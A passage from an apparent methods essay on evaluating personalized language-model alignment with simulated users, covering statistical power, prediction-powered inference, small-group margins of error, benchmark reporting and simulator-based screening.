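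It is hard to decide what counts as wide in a claim about a wide margin. In both main simulations by Kirk and colleagues, the simulated users ranked the personalized model above the prompted one, in agreement with people, who preferred it 65% of the time. But the transcript judges ranked the pooled model above the personalized one, although people preferred the personalized one 51% of the time. In customer service tests, changing only the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by 9 points. A lead should at least be larger than the change from swapping simulators, and it should not coincide with a difference in length or style that simulated judges are known to reward.

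The lead of personalized over pooled training may be much smaller than that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate w at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (w − 0.5)²

independent comparisons. That is about 200 for a win rate of 60%, 780 for 55%, and 20,000 for the 51% from PRISM-X. Simulated users can easily supply 20,000 comparisons, but if the simulator's bias shifts the win rate by a single point, the bias is as large as the effect.

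Even a win rate from real people doesn't establish that a method suits individual users. A rate of 60% could mean that every user prefers the personalized reply 60% of the time, or that 60% of users always prefer it and 40% never do. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by collecting repeated judgments from the same people. With 20 judgments per person, each person's win rate has a margin of error of about 22 points, so a study can estimate how much the benefit varies between users but can rarely determine whether the method works for a particular user. A simulator could replace people here only if it predicted their choices clearly better than a constant guess, which the conversing simulators in PRISM-X did not do.

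### Adding simulated answers to a human sample

Simulated answers can also supplement human ones. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) propose treating a language model's predictions as potentially informative observations and human answers as the gold standard. They use a statistical method called prediction-powered inference, which uses a human sample to correct a larger set of predictions.

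Suppose a researcher wants to know how often users prefer a personalized model to a pooled one. A sample of n people compare the two models, and a simulator predicts each person's verdict from their profile. The simulator also predicts the verdicts of N other people who have supplied profiles but have not judged anything. Let Yᵢ be 1 if person i prefers the personalized model and 0 otherwise, let fᵢ be the simulator's prediction for that person, and let f̃ⱼ be its prediction for one of the others. The estimated win rate is

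θ̂ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ + λ [ (1/N) Σ f̃ⱼ − (1/n) Σ fᵢ ].

For example, suppose that 53% of 200 people prefer the personalized model, and the simulator predicts 64% for the same 200 people and 66% for 10,000 others. The simulator overestimates the preference for personalization by 11 points, but this error is in both predictions and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining 2-point difference suggests that the 200 people happen to like personalization slightly less than the population does. The weight λ determines how much to trust this difference. The estimate is 53% plus λ times 2 points, which is 55% if λ is 1 and 53.4% if λ is 0.2.

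Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the weight that minimizes the variance of the estimate:

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)].

When N is very large and the human and simulated verdicts vary equally, the best weight is their correlation, ρ. The wrong weight can make the estimate less precise than it would be without simulation. With a correlation of 0.2 and a weight of 1, for example, the 200 people would give an estimate only as precise as one from 125 people without simulation.

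With the best weight and a very large simulated sample, n people give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) people would without the simulator. The next table shows this for 200 people. Its middle column gives the accuracy that matches each correlation when the simulator predicts one choice per person, assuming both options are equally popular and the simulator is equally accurate for both.

| Correlation with people's answers | Share of choices predicted correctly | 200 people count as about |
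|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 202 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 208 |
| 0.36 | 68% | 230 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 312 |

The last row may be close to the limit. If people were as inconsistent as the person in the first section's example, even a simulator that always predicted the option each person prefers would be right only 80% of the time. The most accurate predictor of PRISM choices described earlier reached 68%, and it might do worse at choosing between two models that write similar replies.

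A smaller simulated sample helps less, because ρ² in the formula becomes ρ²N/(n + N). At a correlation of 0.6, adding predictions for 200 other people makes the original 200 count as 244. Adding 2,000 makes them count as 297, and simulating more than 2,000 adds little.

The gains in practice have been modest so far. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested the approach on 83 questions from two large American surveys, using language models given people's demographics and economic circumstances. For estimates of average answers, the best language models increased the effective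 sample size by 2.6% on health questions and 2.8% on opinion questions. Conventional statistical models trained on other people's survey answers increased it by about 7% to 12%.

A reward model trained on other people's choices between AI answers could therefore replace the simulated user as the predictor, and might predict better. Language models are more useful when no such training data exists. In one of Wei and Zhu's tests, GPT-5 mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on roughly 1,000 answers.

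A language model's predictions are also more useful for some questions than for others. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) estimates how many human observations a standard prediction algorithm would need to match a language model. At the 95% confidence level, the algorithm would need at least 590 observations to match it on whether someone owns a home, but the lower bound for whether they drink was only 41. Researchers should therefore measure the correlation in their own study instead of borrowing it from another benchmark.

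### Conditions for combining the two samples

The human sample must come from the population the claim is about. Prediction-powered inference corrects the simulator's bias, but it can't correct the bias of an unrepresentative human sample. If all 200 people are students, the result describes students, even with a million simulated answers from other groups. Weighting can help if the researcher knows how the sample differs from the population and the sample includes some people from every relevant group.

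The additional profiles must represent the same population and contain the same kind of information. Invented personas generally don't, so the simulator's average error may differ between them and real profiles, in which case it would no longer cancel. PRISM is a more suitable source. Of its 1,500 participants, 530 returned for the later experiment, and the other 970 could supply the additional profiles if they resemble those who returned. With a correlation of 0.2, adding these profiles would make the 530 people count as about 544.

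Researchers must also build the simulator without the human answers they use for the correction. A researcher who rewrites the persona prompt until the simulator matches the 200 people's verdicts will underestimate its error for everyone else. Researchers can avoid this by using some participants' answers to adjust the prompt and only the rest for the correction.

Chen and colleagues point out that when the same people judge both methods, the relevant correlation is between the difference in human scores and the difference in simulated scores. Suppose some people rate every assistant highly, and the simulator can identify them from their profiles. Its ratings may correlate well with theirs for each method, yet provide no information about which method they prefer.

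Finally, the human sample must be large enough to estimate the weight λ. In theory, the best weight never makes the estimate less precise, but a weight estimated from few people can. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that for normally distributed data and an unlimited simulated sample, the method beats human answers alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). The threshold is 0.07 for 200 people and 0.14 for 50.

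Using the same people to choose the weight and calculate the estimate can also make the confidence interval too narrow. Cross-fitting avoids this by choosing the weight on one half of the sample, applying it to the other half, and then swapping the halves. But it raises the thresholds to 0.10 and 0.21. Verdicts of 0 or 1 are not normally distributed, so these figures are only a guide.

Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the simulator's bias would be just as happy using those answers alone. With a correlation of 0.2, the researcher often would be, because recruiting eight more people is simpler than running and defending a simulation that makes 200 people count as 208. A simulation is more worthwhile when each human judgment is expensive to collect, for example because participants have to use an assistant for a month.

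### What a claim about a small group costs

If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 participants will contain about 50 of its members. With one comparison per person, a win rate near 50% in this group has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25/50), or about 14 points either way. A method that wins 55% of these comparisons could plausibly have a true win rate anywhere from 41% to 69%.

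Simulation narrows this range only a little. With a correlation of 0.2, the 50 people give at most the precision of 52, and the margin remains about 14 points. With a correlation of 0.6, they give the precision of 78, and the margin falls to about 11 points. Both figures ignore the error from estimating the weight with so few people, which could erase the gain at a correlation of 0.2.

Adding simulated members of a small group doesn't remove the need for human ones, because the simulator's error for that group can only be measured against the group's own answers. Suppose a simulator overstates a method's win rate by 10 points in the whole population but by 25 points in the small group, where it reports 70%. Subtracting the overall error gives 60%, which looks like a clear win for the method, but the group's true win rate is 45%. Wei and Zhu likewise warn that good overall accuracy can hide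 poor predictions for a small group, and that a correction based on very few people is unstable.

Reducing the group's margin to 5 points would take about 380 members. Finding them by random sampling would require around 7,700 participants, so it is much cheaper to recruit from the group directly and then reduce its weight in results for the whole population. Dissenters within the group are harder to study. If 30% of the 50 members hold an unusual preference, the sample includes only 15 dissenters, and the margin for them is about 25 points.

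The more groups a benchmark tests, the more likely it is that at least one confidence interval misses its group's true value. With separate 95% intervals for ten independent groups, the chance is about 40%. Researchers should name the groups they care about before looking at the results, or use wider intervals.

### What a benchmark should report

The checklist in *Whose Personae?* asks researchers to document whom their personas represent. For personalized alignment, readers also need evidence about the simulated users' choices. A minimum report would contain:

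- The score of a pooled model trained on the same preferences.
- The score of a constant guess, such as always predicting the most common choice.
- Human self-consistency on the same kind of judgment, including how long people waited before answering again, along with the simulator's raw accuracy.
- The spread across users, measured by how often simulated users disagree about the same pair of answers and how often real people do. Running each persona several times separates lasting differences between users from random variation.
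- Results by group, with the number of real people in each group and the margin of error. Where the data allow, the report should give separate results for people who disagree with most of their group.
- Results from several simulator models, including at least one from outside the family that wrote the personas or the replies. If the winning method changes with the simulator, the report should say so prominently.
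- Results with the order of the answers shuffled, and the share of verdicts that change when the same two answers swap places.

A benchmark that uses recorded choices from identifiable users, as PersonalRewardBench does, can report most of this without new participants. Measuring self-consistency is the exception, because some people have to judge the same answers again. A benchmark with entirely invented users can report results for the pooled model, the constant guess and the simulator models, as well as the effect of order. It has no human data for the rest, so its results can support little beyond claims about following stated preferences.

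### The case for early screening

Requiring human data at every stage would slow research down. Developers try many prompts, training settings and ways of summarizing a user's history, and can't recruit a panel for each one. Kang argues that machine learning advances fastest when researchers can test ideas quickly and cheaply. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) adds that additional simulated answers cost almost nothing, so researchers can use larger samples, which are more likely to detect a difference of a given size.

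The statistical argument is correct for differences between simulated scores, but those differences may not match the differences between human scores. If real users prefer the personalized model 51% of the time and simulated users prefer the pooled one 51% of the time, then 20,000 simulated comparisons have about an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant preference for the pooled model.

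Screening is better justified, because even a poor simulator can improve on choosing at random. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a method, and their real and simulated scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. (This correlation is across versions of the method, whereas ρ above was across users.) The version with the highest simulated score will have a real score that is, on average, 1.87r standard deviations better than that of a version chosen at random. If r is 0.5, the expected gain is 0.93 standard deviations.

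The same calculation explains why the winner's simulated score should not be reported as the result. With r at 0.5, that score averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, twice the winner's real advantage. Among 1,000 versions, the winner scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in simulation and 1.6 in reality. The search has found a method that is better but also benefits more from the simulator's errors. Kang's condition that developers see only total scores makes it harder to exploit particular simulated users, but the search can still favor methods that benefit from the simulator's errors.

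Screening works when r is clearly above zero, which is most likely when the versions differ in ways that nearly everyone notices, such as broken memory or confusing replies. Screening can do harm when r is negative. If a simulated judge scores a version higher for every mention of the user's interests, and real users find the mentions tiresome, the screen will discard the best versions. When versions differ mainly in how well they fit individuals, r may be close to zero. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar limit in social science. Across four simulated experiments, a language model predicted the correct direction for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were relatively small.

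Simulated users are also useful for finding failures, and they can be much less realistic for this purpose. If an assistant reveals one user's medical history to another during a simulated conversation, developers can confirm the fault by reading the transcript, even if no real person talks like the simulated user. But a simulation without failures is weaker evidence that the assistant is safe, because simulated users may never raise the subjects that cause it to fail.

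Screening with simulated users is therefore reasonable when the surviving versions go on to a test with people and the published claim rests on that test. The human test will probably expose a false success, but it will not recover a good method that the simulator rejected. A team can estimate how often the simulator rejects good methods by including a few randomly chosen rejects in the human test. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories report how they used simulations during exploration alongside the final human results. Over time, such reports would show how well simulated rankings predict human results for each kind of method.
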